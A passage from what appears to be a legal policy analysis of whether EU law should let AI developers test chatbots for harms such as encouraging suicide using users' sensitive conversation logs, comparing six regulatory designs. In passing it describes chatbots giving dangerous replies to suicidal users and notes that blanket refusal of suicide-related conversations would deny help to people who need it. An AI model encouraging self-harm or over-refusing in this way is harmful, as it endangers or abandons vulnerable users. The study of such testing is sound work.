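Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion*, trace how this protection ended. In 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence drafted a law to open the records to investigators. Census Bureau director William Austin opposed it, and the government dropped the plan, partly because it would have discouraged people from answering the census. Austin had to retire in 1941. His successor, J.C. Capt, supported a similar bill, which stalled in the House of Representatives, and then proposed an executive order, which also failed. In March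 1942, Congress lifted the protection through an amendment to the Second War Powers Act that Capt had promoted.

By then the bureau was already helping the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast by supplying tables of how many lived in each small area. The confidentiality rule did not prevent this because the tables named nobody, but they still showed the army where to look. The government incarcerated the people it removed. A federal commission later attributed the policy to "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership".

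The new law also let the Census Bureau share individual records. In August 1943 the Secret Service asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington while investigating reported threats to the president, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The bureau released the information seven days later. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that Seltzer took this speed as a sign that such requests were routine, which is plausible but unproven. The wartime provision expired in 1947.

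The statutory promise failed as a safeguard. It held while the bureau's director defended it, but a later Congress was free to change it, and the records still contained people's names. The small-area tables show a separate weakness, which is that a rule protecting only individuals does not stop the government from targeting a group. Statistics Netherlands reduced this risk in the student-grant audit by withholding figures for very small groups.

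European lawmakers have widened the bias exception once, by replacing Article 10(5) of the AI Act with Article 4a. This was not an abuse in itself, because they did it openly and before anyone had used the original exception.

Widening access is more troubling when it reaches data people gave under narrower rules, as happened in 1942. noyb makes this complaint about Article 88bis, the proposed lawful basis for AI, because it could cover messages people wrote decades ago. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* warns that companies increasingly treat AI training as a purpose of its own, separate from what the finished system will do. That would make it easier to reuse old data for almost any product.

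### The harm of refusing access

These cases do not show how often lawful access leads to abuse. Researchers who use sensitive data properly rarely make the news, and some abuses are never discovered.

Refusing access also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. In the Dutch student-grant case, nobody could measure the unequal treatment, or find the step that caused most of it, until auditors could compare students by origin.

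Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and that 0.07% of them show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the share OpenAI estimated for its own users. If the chatbot responds dangerously to 1% of these 70,000 people, it endangers 700 people a week. A developer that cannot examine real conversations may not learn of the problem until some of these people have been harmed.

Even in the Royal Free case, critics did not object to testing itself. The National Data Guardian, who advises the British health service on confidentiality, said she and her panel "entirely accept the importance of careful clinical safety testing", according to a statement by the Royal Free. An untested app that missed kidney injuries could have killed patients. WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017) reports that the ICO asked the hospital to sign an undertaking to follow the law. The hospital kept using the app.

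The cases therefore support requiring effective safeguards more than they support refusing access entirely. Refusal would make sense only where other data would do, or where no safeguard could reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

### Which safeguard addresses which abuse

Each kind of abuse needs its own safeguard, because a data holder with an honest purpose can still leak data, and good security doesn't prevent use for a dishonest purpose. The middle column of this table lists safeguards that depend only on the data holder's word, and the right column lists those that involve an outside check, a technical barrier or a legal limit.

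| Abuse | Rests only on the data holder's word | Does not rest only on its word |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse for another purpose | A policy against reuse | A separate system that blocks exports, with outside inspection |
| False safety label | The company's own description of the test | A test plan lodged with an authority beforehand, and a later check against it |
| Over-collection | The company's own judgement of what it needs | An outside body that draws the sample and holds back the rest |
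| Leaks and insider misuse | Training and confidentiality agreements | Technical limits on copying, and prompt outside review of access logs |
| Seizure | A promise to delete the data or resist demands | Not storing the data, early deletion that an outsider verifies, or a legal ban on other uses |
| Widening | A promise not to use new powers on old data | An expiry date in the law, verified deletion, and courts that can strike down a wider law |

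Article 4a addresses much of this list by requiring technical limits on reuse, controlled access, deletion and a written justification. But the company itself builds the limits, keeps the access records and judges whether it needs the data. Until an authority inspects them, the public can only rely on the company's claim that it complies.

The safeguards against seizure of the data and widening of its permitted uses are the weakest. A European ban on using test data in court would not necessarily bind an American judge, and a later parliament can repeal an expiry date. The CJEU can strike down an EU law, but it struck down the Data Retention Directive only after the directive had been in place for eight years. Deletion is the only protection that a later court order or law cannot undo, provided the company has deleted every copy.

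Some safeguards also conflict. An auditor cannot repeat a test if the developer has deleted the data, so she must check the work as it happens or rely on the access logs and final totals. Giving the data to a statistics office protects people against the developer, but it creates a collection that a government can demand. The Census Bureau held such a collection in 1942. LinkedIn avoids putting everything in one place by having one team hold the ethnicity estimates and another hold the test results. But if both teams work for the same company, a single court order can reach them both.

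## Does the bias exception justify one for safety testing?

With Article 4a, EU lawmakers accepted that a good enough reason can justify letting companies use sensitive data to test AI. Supporters of a safety-testing exception could argue that other dangers are an equally good reason. The legal literature discussed here deals with bias, so this is a reconstruction of their best argument:

1. Preventing serious harm from AI is a public interest at least as weighty as preventing discrimination.
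2. Some tests for such harm are impossible without sensitive data.
3. Lawmakers can define the purpose narrowly enough for a law.
4. The people whose data the testers use stand to benefit.
5. Safeguards that work for a bias test also work for a safety test.
6. Companies correct the problems they find.

If all six premises are true, anyone who accepts the bias exception should accept a safety-testing exception too. Because this is an argument from precedent, safety testing only has to meet each premise about as well as bias testing does.

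### The weight of the public interest

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination, but no article mentions safety from AI. A critic could therefore say that safety testing, unlike bias testing, limits the right to data protection for the sake of a policy goal rather than another fundamental right.

However, the Charter also protects life and physical and mental integrity, and a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself threatens both. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025), a study of discrimination law and the AI Act, notes that fundamental rights have no fixed order and that lawmakers must balance them case by case, so nobody can show in the abstract that these rights outrank equality. But they don't have to outrank it, because Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR requires only a substantial public interest.

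Article 4a supports the premise, because it covers biases likely to affect people's health and safety. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice only to diabetics of Turkish origin, preventing this is a substantial public interest. The interest seems no less substantial if the chatbot endangers all diabetics.

The CJEU has also accepted aims that seem less pressing. Tar (2026), in *Publishing athlete doping details can comply with data rules*, reports on a July ruling about four athletes who argued that Austria's practice of publishing doping sanctions with athletes' names unlawfully processed their health data. The Court held that publication can be lawful if it is proportionate and the authorities assess the case beforehand. If clean sport is an important enough aim to justify publishing athletes' names, suicide prevention surely is too, although each use of the data must still be proportionate.

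Discrimination by software is well documented, while some dangers of frontier AI, such as a pandemic that a model helped to cause, are still predictions. This difference matters little here, because tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons rarely need personal data. The tests that do need personal data mostly concern familiar harms, such as suicide and fraud, for which the first premise holds.

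### Two kinds of need

A bias test compares groups, so it usually needs sensitive data to identify who belongs to each group. In many safety tests, the material happens to contain sensitive details that the test does not need. For example, a tester could use conversations that never mention anyone's illness or religion to count how often a chatbot helps fraudsters.

This objection does not apply to every safety test, because strict necessity depends on whether less intrusive data would work, not on why the sensitive data are there. A tester who wants to know how a chatbot responds to suicidal users has to find those users, so information about their mental health is as essential as ethnicity is in a bias test. Even where the sensitive details are incidental, removing them from free text is unreliable and can distort the result.

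Some safety tests do need sensitive data, because invented conversations cannot show how often real users encounter a failure, and volunteers' conversations show it only roughly. But this is a reason to permit a few kinds of test, not safety testing in general.

### Can a law define safety?

Discrimination law gives bias testing fairly clear limits. Two EU directives from 2000 prohibit discrimination on particular grounds, including ethnic origin, religion and disability. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on one of these grounds, and Meding points out that it does not require intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Courts have applied these definitions for decades.

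"Safety" has no comparable limits. The AI Act defines systemic risk, but even that definition extends to harm to society as a whole. A company could study what keeps lonely users talking and call it a test for emotional dependence. Van Bekkum notes that the CJEU expected the Data Retention Directive to be "precisely circumscribed" so that it went no further than strictly necessary. A law that simply permitted "safety testing" would probably fail that standard.

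But what counts as bias is less clear than this comparison suggests. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race and a long list of others. Meding concludes that only the listed grounds count, but the words "such as" suggest that they are examples. He also notes that it is unsettled how far EU law recognises discrimination based only on a combination of grounds, for instance against older women but not against older men or younger women.

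The AI Act does not define bias either. Meding borrows a definition from a 2021 European Commission document, "systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes", and cites a survey that distinguishes 21 kinds of bias. Lawmakers still adopted Article 4a, and limited it mainly by a bias's likely effects.

A safety-testing exception could avoid the vague word by listing harms one by one. The AI Act already uses this method for police use of live facial recognition in public places, which Article 5 generally prohibits. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the police may use it for only three aims:

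- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects of listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete everything if the authority refuses. The list of three aims permits far fewer uses than a general term such as "public safety" would have.

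A list for AI testing might include encouraging suicide or self-harm, revealing memorised personal data and helping users commit fraud. Lawmakers would still have to decide what each entry covers. A chatbot that recommends a method of suicide clearly encourages it, but one that merely fails to mention a helpline may not.

The list would also leave out harms that nobody had foreseen, and finding those is one of the best reasons for reading real conversations. Lawmakers could add them later, but only after someone had discovered them another way. The purpose can therefore be narrow enough for a tester who knows what she is looking for, but not for one who wants to search for anything that might have gone wrong.

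### Who benefits from the test

When a bank uses ethnicity data to check whether its AI system rejects too many minority applicants, the minority bears some of the risk of a leak but also gains from a fairer system. When an AI company uses conversation logs for safety testing, the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. Suppose a man told a chatbot about his panic attacks and his sister's drinking, and then closed his account. He gains nothing if next year's model gives other people better answers, and his sister may never have used a chatbot. If the company searches the logs for fraud, it reads innocent users' conversations mainly to protect strangers.

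Bias tests do not always benefit the people whose data they use either. If a test compares equal numbers of minority members and other people, half the people whose ethnicity the company records are in the comparison group and have little to gain. A job applicant whose rejection helps reveal a bias may have found other work by the time the employer corrects it.

The EDPB and EDPS supported extending the bias exception because of the wider risk to later users "and even to society as a whole". They did not assume that the people in the data set would benefit. Article 9(2)(g) likewise requires a benefit to the public, not to each of those people.

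The proposed GDPR amendments also treat the two kinds of benefit together. In a Council of the EU working document from March, the recital that mentions both removing bias and safe outputs calls for considering whether a company's interest is beneficial for "the data subject and society at large". But this recital concerns only the lawful basis for processing personal data, not the ban on using sensitive data.

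The difference between the two kinds of test still matters politically. Members of an ethnic minority often have organisations that can say whether they want a test and object to a careless one. The relatives and colleagues whom users mention to a chatbot have no such organisation, and most do not know that a company holds information about them.

The fourth premise is therefore false as a general claim about safety tests, though it is partly true of users in crisis, who may return to the same chatbot. This does not defeat the whole argument, because lawmakers accepted the bias exception without fully relying on that premise. But people who gain nothing from a test have a stronger claim to protection from its risks.

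### A test table and a store of conversations

A company can often test for bias with a small table. Each row records one person's group and what the AI system decided about them. Software calculates an error rate for each group, then the company keeps the rates and deletes the table.

Tests on conversations may require hundreds of thousands of records, because some failures are rare. Because developers keep changing their models, they would also like a constant supply. The six conditions of Article 4a suit such a store much less well than they suit the table:

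| Condition in Article 4a | One-off table for a bias test | Standing store of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Other data would not work | The company can check this once, before the test | It must check again for every new search |
| (b) Limits on reuse, and pseudonymisation | Numbers can replace names, and the labels have few other uses | The text may identify people, and is valuable for training and advertising |
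| (c) Controlled access | Software can calculate the result without showing anyone the labels | Staff must read some conversations to check what the software found |
| (d) No access for other parties | Outsiders can often work with the totals | Outside clinicians cannot judge replies they may not read |
| (e) Deletion | The test has a natural end | New conversations keep replacing the old ones |
| (f) Written reasons | The company justifies a search for one suspected bias | A general reason such as "monitoring" would fit almost any search |

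This comparison is somewhat unfair to safety testing, because a safety test does not need a permanent store. A company can draw a sample to answer one question, set a date for deleting it and keep only the results. It probably already holds the conversations so that users can reopen them. If so, searching a sample adds less risk than collecting new data would, provided the company does not keep every conversation longer in case it wants to run future tests.

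The comparison also understates the privacy risk of bias testing. A test of whether a chatbot gives one ethnic group worse medical advice may also need real conversations, and Article 4a permits it under the same six conditions. If those conditions do not adequately protect conversations, they are already inadequate for some bias tests.

How well the safeguards work therefore depends more on the form of the data and how long the company keeps them than on whether the test concerns bias or another harm. The fifth premise is reasonable for a fixed sample with an end date, but it fails for a standing store of data, where deletion and written reasons would provide little protection.

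### From findings to corrections

Using sensitive data to find a problem helps nobody if the company doesn't fix it. Even a company that wants to fix the problem may not know how. If a developer makes its chatbot refuse every conversation about suicide, the number of dangerous replies will fall, but the chatbot will also give no help to people who need it.

Correcting bias has similar difficulties. Van Bekkum calls measuring bias a more exact science than preventing discrimination. For example, the common measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose one group repays its loans less often than another. Unless a bank's AI system predicts perfectly, its predictions cannot be equally reliable for both groups if it also makes each type of mistake equally often in both.

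The bank therefore has to choose which kind of fairness it wants. Meding warns that a developer can pick whichever measure makes its system look fair, which is called "fairness hacking". A count of dangerous replies is easier to interpret, but a developer can manipulate that too by changing the definition of "dangerous".

The law does not guarantee that companies will correct bias either, since Article 4a(2) does not require them to. Where Article 55 obliges a provider to reduce systemic risks, the law makes a correction more likely after a safety finding than after most bias findings. The sixth premise is uncertain, but no more so for safety than for bias.

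### What kind of precedent is Article 4a?

The comparison with bias testing is strongest for safety tests that look for a named harm in a fixed sample of data. Whether the bias exception is a precedent for a safety testing exception depends on what "precedent" means. A precedent can be a rule that courts must apply to similar cases, evidence of what lawmakers will accept, or a model for drafting a new law.

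A company might ask a court to apply Article 4a by analogy, arguing that the reasons for permitting bias tests apply equally to tests for self-harm. The court would almost certainly refuse, because the CJEU reads the ban on sensitive data broadly and its exceptions narrowly. If courts extended an exception whenever a company had a similar and equally good reason, the ban would soon stop being the general rule.

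In its 2023 Meta judgment, the Court read "manifestly made public" narrowly. According to the ruling as reproduced by FRA, someone who presses a "Like" button on a website about an illness has not manifestly made anything public unless they explicitly chose beforehand, for instance in their settings, to let an unlimited number of people see it.

In October 2024 the Court ruled in another case against Meta, brought by Max Schrems, who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, gathered outside its platform, to show him personalised advertising. A case summary, *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta*, adds that the GDPR's limits on reusing data for new purposes still apply when a company meets the conditions of an exception. A developer that lawfully obtained conversations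 for a bias test therefore could not assume that it may also use them for a safety test.

The Court takes a similar approach to the lawful bases in Article 6. According to another summary, *CJEU, Judgment of 1 August 2022, C-184/20, Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, the Court treats that list as exhaustive and restrictive, so a company cannot add a seventh basis by analogy.

The history of the bias exception is another reason not to read it as covering safety testing. Article 10(5) did not cover the dating app Breeze, even though Breeze also had to correct bias, and lawmakers changed the law to include such companies. In Recital 9 of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council called it "necessary to extend the legal basis". Since bias testing on a different kind of system required an amendment, testing for a different kind of harm surely requires one too.

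The CJEU's narrow reading limits courts and companies, but lawmakers can still create another exception. Article 4a is good evidence that they are willing to let private companies use sensitive data to test AI, without asking an authority first, if the purpose is specific and the conditions are strict. They have also become more willing since 2024, extending the permission to companies with no duty to look for bias.

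The same regulation contains some evidence that lawmakers also value tests for other harms. In Recital 13, the European Parliament and Council state that the new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material should not prevent red teaming to check whether a system complies with the ban, where national law provides a defence. But this gives testers no access to users' data. The lawmakers did not address such access, perhaps because they rejected the idea or because nobody raised it.

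Opponents object that one exception can serve as an argument for the next. EDRi and its allies called the 2026 amendments a "dangerous precedent" for the proposed changes to the GDPR. They warned that any political majority could use the same fast procedure to reopen settled protections. The EDPB and EDPS were less hostile, but they also insisted in their opinion that exceptions to the ban "should be narrowly defined", which is advice to lawmakers as well as judges.

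The risk that one exception becomes a precedent for others is a serious objection to copying the bias exception merely because it exists. The objection is weaker if each new exception has to be justified from scratch. A company that wanted sensitive data to make its chatbot more entertaining could not show a substantial public interest, so a safety-testing exception would not be a useful precedent for it.

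Lawmakers have already used the old bias exception as a template once, when they wrote Article 4a. They kept the six conditions of Article 10(5) almost unchanged and applied them to many more companies. A safety-testing exception could copy the requirements to try other data first and to give written reasons. The rules on deletion and on access by other parties would need more work, because they suit tabular data better than collections of conversations.

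Paragraph 1 is a better model than paragraph 2 because it ties the permission to a duty to test. A safety-testing exception could likewise refer to Article 55, so that the permission would cover the same tests as the duty.

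## Design options for a safety-testing exception

Anyone drafting a safety-testing exception would have to make ten choices:

| Choice | Looser answer | Stricter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test | Any provider or deployer | Organisations that an authority has named |
| For which harms | "Safety" | A closed list, such as encouraging suicide |
| On which data | Anything the company holds | A fixed sample whose size the tester has justified |
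| Who judges necessity | The company | An authority, before the test |
| Where the data stay | On the company's ordinary systems | In a separate environment under outside control |
| How long | Until the company has finished with them | Until a date fixed in advance |
| What happens to the results | The company keeps them | The company reports them and corrects the problem |
| Who checks | An authority, if someone complains | An outsider, during or soon after each test |
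| What remedy people have | A complaint or a claim for damages | Also notice and a chance to opt out beforehand |
| When the law expires | Never | After a few years, unless lawmakers renew it |

The six designs below differ mainly in who judges necessity and where the data stay. Lawmakers could combine any of them with most other design choices. For example, a deletion deadline works whether the company or a regulator approves the test.

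Nobody appears to have proposed permitting the use of sensitive data to test frontier AI for harms other than bias. The five designs for such a permission therefore adapt proposals about bias or existing laws.

### The case: users who disclose suicidal thoughts

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its general-purpose chatbot encourages or helps users to harm themselves after they disclose suicidal thoughts. It expects a rate of about 1% and wants to measure it to within a quarter of a percentage point, with 95% confidence. It needs about this many conversations that contain such a disclosure:

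n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.0025² ≈ 6,100

If one conversation in 1,000 contains a disclosure, software has to search about 6.1 million conversations to collect the sample. The search affects far more people than the sample does, but only software reads their words, and only briefly. The sample brings together some of the most private conversations the company holds, and clinicians must read at least some of them to check the software's grading. An exception has to cover both the search and the sample, because the search also processes health data.

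### No new exception

Without a new exception, the developer can use invented conversations and real ones from users who give explicit consent. It might also rely on national research law for a single study.

Developers can learn a good deal this way. Anthropic has published results from three kinds of test on its Claude models, in a post on protecting users' wellbeing. The model answered single invented messages, handled longer invented conversations, or took over real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button. Older models had sometimes handled those real conversations badly, so the newer model had to change course. The table shows how often two models from 2025 responded appropriately:

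| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Single invented messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Longer invented conversations | 56% | 86% |
| Real conversations shared by users | 36% | 91% |

The older model looked almost as good as its successor when tested on single messages. The longer invented conversations revealed its weakness without using anyone's data, which is a point in favour of having no exception. But none of these tests measures how often users get a bad answer. Anthropic notes that the real conversations measure recovery from an older model's mistakes, not how Claude responds from the start.

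Outside researchers also use donated or simulated material. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test called DelusionEval from real transcripts of people who reported psychological harm. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the research organisation Transluce tested dozens of models on 14 behaviours related to mental health. To make Transluce's simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their own users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns instead of the conversations. The companies still had to process sensitive data to find those patterns, and in Europe they would need an exception for that scan.

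In the suicide case, the developer could test its chatbot on invented patients and on volunteers' conversations, but could not search the 6.1 million. It would have to tell volunteers the purpose, so a click on a general feedback button might not be enough. The AI Act sets a good standard, although it applies to a different kind of trial, in which a system is tested in real-world conditions. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, participants must know everything about the test relevant to their decision.

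Whether volunteers could supply enough conversations depends on the size of the company. If 2% of users volunteered and disclosed suicidal thoughts as often as everyone else, a chatbot with a billion conversations a month would yield 20,000 suitable ones, which is more than enough. A chatbot with ten million would yield only 200, and the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, larger than the rate the developer wants to measure.

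This design is cheap and available now, but companies could stretch consent beyond what users understood, for instance with a vague sentence in the settings. More seriously, some dangerous failures will go unnoticed.

### Self-assessment under a wider Article 4a

Lawmakers could add a list of harms to Article 4a and keep its six conditions. The EU already uses this design for bias. Outside the EU, Britain has an exception for anti-discrimination work, and van Bekkum counts six other countries and territories that have one, including Ghana and South Africa.

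The developer could then search its logs and keep the 6,100 conversations. It would have to record why invented conversations were not enough, limit and log access to the sample, and delete it afterwards. It would not have to tell anyone about the test.

The existing ban on access by other parties would prevent the developer from showing the conversations to independent clinicians, so it would have to employ its own. Article 4a also covers correcting a bias as well as detecting it, so the developer could argue that it may train its next model on the conversations to correct the dangerous replies. Deleting the conversations afterwards would not remove anything the model had memorised.

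Self-assessment costs little more than legal advice and good security, and a company could start within days. It also leaves the most room for false safety labels and over-collection, because nobody would question the company's account of a test unless someone complained. Users are unlikely to complain about a test they don't know about.

### Approval of each test

A data protection authority could instead approve each test before it begins. The closest model in the AI Act is the rule that police need approval from a court or independent authority to use live facial recognition. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, that body may approve a use only if objective evidence or clear indications show that it is necessary and proportionate, and it must limit the period, area and people covered.

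The GDPR also contains part of the procedure. Article 36 requires a company to consult the authority before any processing that would remain high-risk despite its precautions. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice, or up to fourteen if the case is complex. Member states may also require its authorisation for processing in some public-interest tasks. But advice under Article 36 does not lift the ban on using sensitive data, so lawmakers would still have to write the exception.

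In the suicide case, the developer would submit a plan stating the harm, how many conversations it wanted to search and keep, who would read them and when it would delete them. The authority could ask for a smaller test. If a margin of error of half a percentage point were enough, the developer would need only about 1,500 disclosures, which would mean searching 1.5 million conversations. It would have to apply again to search for a different harm.

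The main drawback of requiring approval is delay. A developer that updates its chatbot every month might get permission to test a version it has already replaced. The authority could avoid this by approving one plan for a series of versions, which would also reduce the number of applications. If fifty developers each applied separately for a monthly test, they would submit 600 applications a year, and few data protection authorities have the clinicians and statisticians to judge them.

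An urgent procedure would help after a death linked to an AI system. The emergency rule for facial recognition would be a poor model, because a developer whose request was later refused might have to discard the finding that its chatbot was encouraging suicide. A better rule would make the developer delete the conversations but let it fix the chatbot. Fines could deter companies from inventing emergencies.

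Approval makes it harder to disguise product research as safety work, though the authority still depends on the applicant's description. It also does not stop a company from later copying the sample or using it for something else. Preventing this requires inspections, which cost more.

### Licensed testers

A licence would approve the organisation instead of each test. Britain's defence for authorised testers of illegal content works this way. The vetting of researchers under the Digital Services Act is similar, but researchers need approval for each project. A licence could specify which harms the holder may test for and what security and staff qualifications it needs. The holder could be the developer's safety team or an outside body, such as a university hospital.

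A licensed team could repeat the suicide test whenever the chatbot changed. The team would have to notify the authority of each test and accept inspections. A developer without a licence would have to hire a licence holder.

An outside tester would also need a legal right to draw the sample, so that the developer could not leave out the worst conversations. The law would therefore have to exempt the tester from Article 4a's ban on access by other parties.

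Getting a licence might take months, but each later test could start within days. The fees and security requirements would favour large organisations. Outside testers might hesitate to criticise developers who pay them. A team with a licence to study suicide might gradually use the same conversations to study loneliness or spending habits. The authority can revoke a licence, but may be reluctant to if only two or three organisations can do the work.

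### A secure environment run by an intermediary

In this design, a public body or trusted intermediary runs the test and releases only the results. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical side. People with defined roles work on the data inside a secure processing environment, which logs what they do and stops them from importing other data without permission. Nothing leaves the environment without a review, known as an airlock, and a table that might identify someone goes back for revision.

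Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested a similar role for statistics offices in testing for discrimination. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation, will also use secure environments when most of its rules on reusing health data begin to apply in 2029. Researchers and companies will need a permit and may take out only non-personal data. The regulation mainly covers records from health care and related services, so it would probably not give anyone access to a general-purpose chatbot's logs.

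The suicide test could work as follows:

1. The intermediary runs its search software on the developer's servers, so that the 6.1 million conversations never leave them.
2. It copies the 6,100 relevant conversations into the secure environment and removes names and other identifying details.
3. Clinicians grade the chatbot's replies there. To test a new version, the intermediary has it write fresh replies to the same messages.
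4. The airlock releases the totals, for example 61 dangerous replies in 6,100 conversations.
5. The intermediary deletes the sample.

The developer would have to supply a copy of the new model or a sealed connection to it. Since developers guard their models closely, the environment might have to be in the developer's own data centre but under the intermediary's control.

The developer could not take the conversations out or train a model on them. Engineers would still need examples to correct the failure, so clinicians could write new conversations that provoke the same dangerous reply without repeating anyone's words.

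Anything released through the airlock needs careful checking, even if it contains only totals. Brännvall and colleagues warn that several tables from the same data can together reveal more than each does alone. The risk is greater if a model trained on the conversations leaves the environment, because nobody can withdraw it once it has been shared. Testing the model for memorised data gives limited reassurance. If the test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, it will flag about one of 1,000 training records even when the model has memorised none of them, so a real leak affecting a few people might not stand out.

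A secure environment might reduce the need for an exception but would not remove it. According to Brännvall and colleagues, the EDPB accepts in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, published in July 2026, that data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Clinicians who cannot identify anyone might therefore fall outside the GDPR. But a long conversation can be enough to identify its author, and the developer's logs remain personal data when the intermediary searches them.

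Anthropic has tried a version in which the company is the intermediary. Outside partners wrote research questions, and Anthropic helped them set up its analysis software, Anthropic Insights. They tested it on WildChat, the public collection of chats, before Anthropic ran it on Claude users' conversations. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* names the partners as METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and reports that they received only aggregate findings.

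This is faster and cheaper than setting up a public body. Anthropic says it did not steer the partners' questions towards flattering results, but it controls the conversations and the software, so the partners cannot easily check that the data are complete. Protecting privacy can also make the results harder to check. In a separate study of how people use Claude for emotional support, Anthropic compared its software's labels with human judgements only on conversations that users had chosen to share.

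An independent intermediary would probably be the most expensive design. It could take a year or more to set up, and each test would take weeks. Van Bekkum mentions that a statistics office and a company could test an AI system together using encrypted computation, much as LinkedIn's two teams do. For a large language model, this would probably require too much extra computing to be practical.

The intermediary would prevent most abuse by the developer, and deleting each sample after the test would limit what hackers or a government could take from the intermediary.

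### Protected self-testing in American credit law

American lenders have used a different design since 2003. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids a lender to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the current text. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may ask anyway in order to test whether it complies with the Act. It must tell the applicant:

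- that she does not have to answer;
- that the lender wants the information to monitor its compliance with the Act;
- that federal law forbids discrimination based on her answer or her refusal to give one;
- that the lender will note certain information from her appearance or surname if she does not provide it, where this applies.

The lender also gets a privilege, so others generally cannot obtain the results or use them against it. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997) introduced this privilege after Congress amended the Act to encourage voluntary testing. The Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) added the permission to collect the data.

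The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* bars government agencies and applicants from using the results of a lender's self-test to show that the lender broke the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The privilege also covers drafts and working papers, but not the fact that a test took place or its method, scope or dates. If a court finds a violation or the lender admits one, the results can help determine the penalty or remedy.

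If the test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender qualifies for this protection only by taking action that is reasonably likely to remedy the violation's cause and effects. This can mean changing a policy, retraining staff, or offering a loan and compensation to an applicant whom the test identified as a victim. Article 4a gives companies no comparable incentive to correct the problems they find.

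The privilege has three limits that matter for AI. It applies only to voluntary tests, not to data collection that a law or authority requires. It covers only tests that create new information, for instance by sending fictitious applicants to a branch or surveying real applicants, so a statistical analysis of existing loan files does not qualify. The lender also loses the privilege by voluntarily disclosing any results to an applicant, an agency or the public, although it may show them to an outside auditor.

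In April 2026 the CFPB changed what counts as discrimination under the Act with a new rule that removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal effects (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in court in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

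The CFPB mentions no change to the self-test provisions in its summary, but the new rule may narrow them indirectly. A self-test must measure compliance with the Act or Regulation B. If neutral policies with unequal effects no longer violate either, a lender that wants to measure only those effects may lose both the privilege and the permission to ask about race. Lawmakers or regulators who narrow a legal duty also narrow any permission to test that depends on it.

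A rule copied word for word from Regulation B would not permit the suicide test. The developer could send simulated users to its chatbot or survey real ones, but it could not search its logs, because that would be an analysis of existing records. Replaying conversations with a new model might qualify because it produces new replies, but the developer would still have to search the logs for suitable conversations. European lawmakers would have to extend the permission to existing conversations. They would also have to drop the requirement that the test be voluntary, at least for providers that Article 55 requires to test.

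With those changes, the developer could run the full test itself and keep the results out of lawsuits over the harm. It would lose that protection if it published the results or failed to correct a dangerous reply. Losing protection for publishing is hard to reconcile with the duty to report serious incidents, and it would discourage developers from sharing failures that others could learn from.

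Suppose a mother sues after her son's suicide. By analogy with loan files, she could still obtain his conversations with the chatbot, because they existed before the test. But she could not use the developer's finding that the chatbot had given hundreds of other people the same advice, even if that finding proved that the company knew of the danger. European law is moving in the opposite direction with the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence.

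Protected self-testing is cheap and quick, and it may encourage testing by companies that avoid it for fear that a claimant's lawyer would use the results against them. It does little to prevent the reuse or over-collection of sensitive data, and it lets a company lawfully conceal a failure it knows about.

### The six designs compared

| Design | What the developer could do in the suicide case | Cost and speed | Main abuse left open |
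|---|---|---|---|
| No new exception | Test on invented and volunteered conversations | Cheap, available now | Stretching users' consent |
| Self-assessment | Run the full test in-house | Cheap, starts within days | False safety labels and over-collection |
| Approval of each test | Run the test that the authority approved | Costly for the authority, two to three months | Copying or reuse after approval |
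| Licensed testers | Have a licensed team run the full test and repeat it for new versions | Months for a licence, then days | Gradual reuse, and testers who depend on developers |
| Secure environment | Receive totals and newly written examples | Highest cost, perhaps a year to set up, then weeks | Leaks from the intermediary, or seizure |
| Protected self-testing | Use simulated users and surveys, or run the full test if the law also covered existing logs | Cheap, starts within days | Concealing known failures |

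The cost and speed figures are estimates, except for the approval period, which follows Article 36 of the GDPR. The designs can be combined. For example, a licensed tester could work in a secure environment, and any design that permits the full test could include a duty to correct failures.

### Elements of a narrow clause

A narrow clause could take the following elements from the different designs:

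1. **A responsible tester.** Only a provider with a duty to test under Article 55, or a tester whom an authority has authorised, may use the clause. Someone must be answerable for the data, and most companies that merely use a chatbot have no need to search for its general failures.
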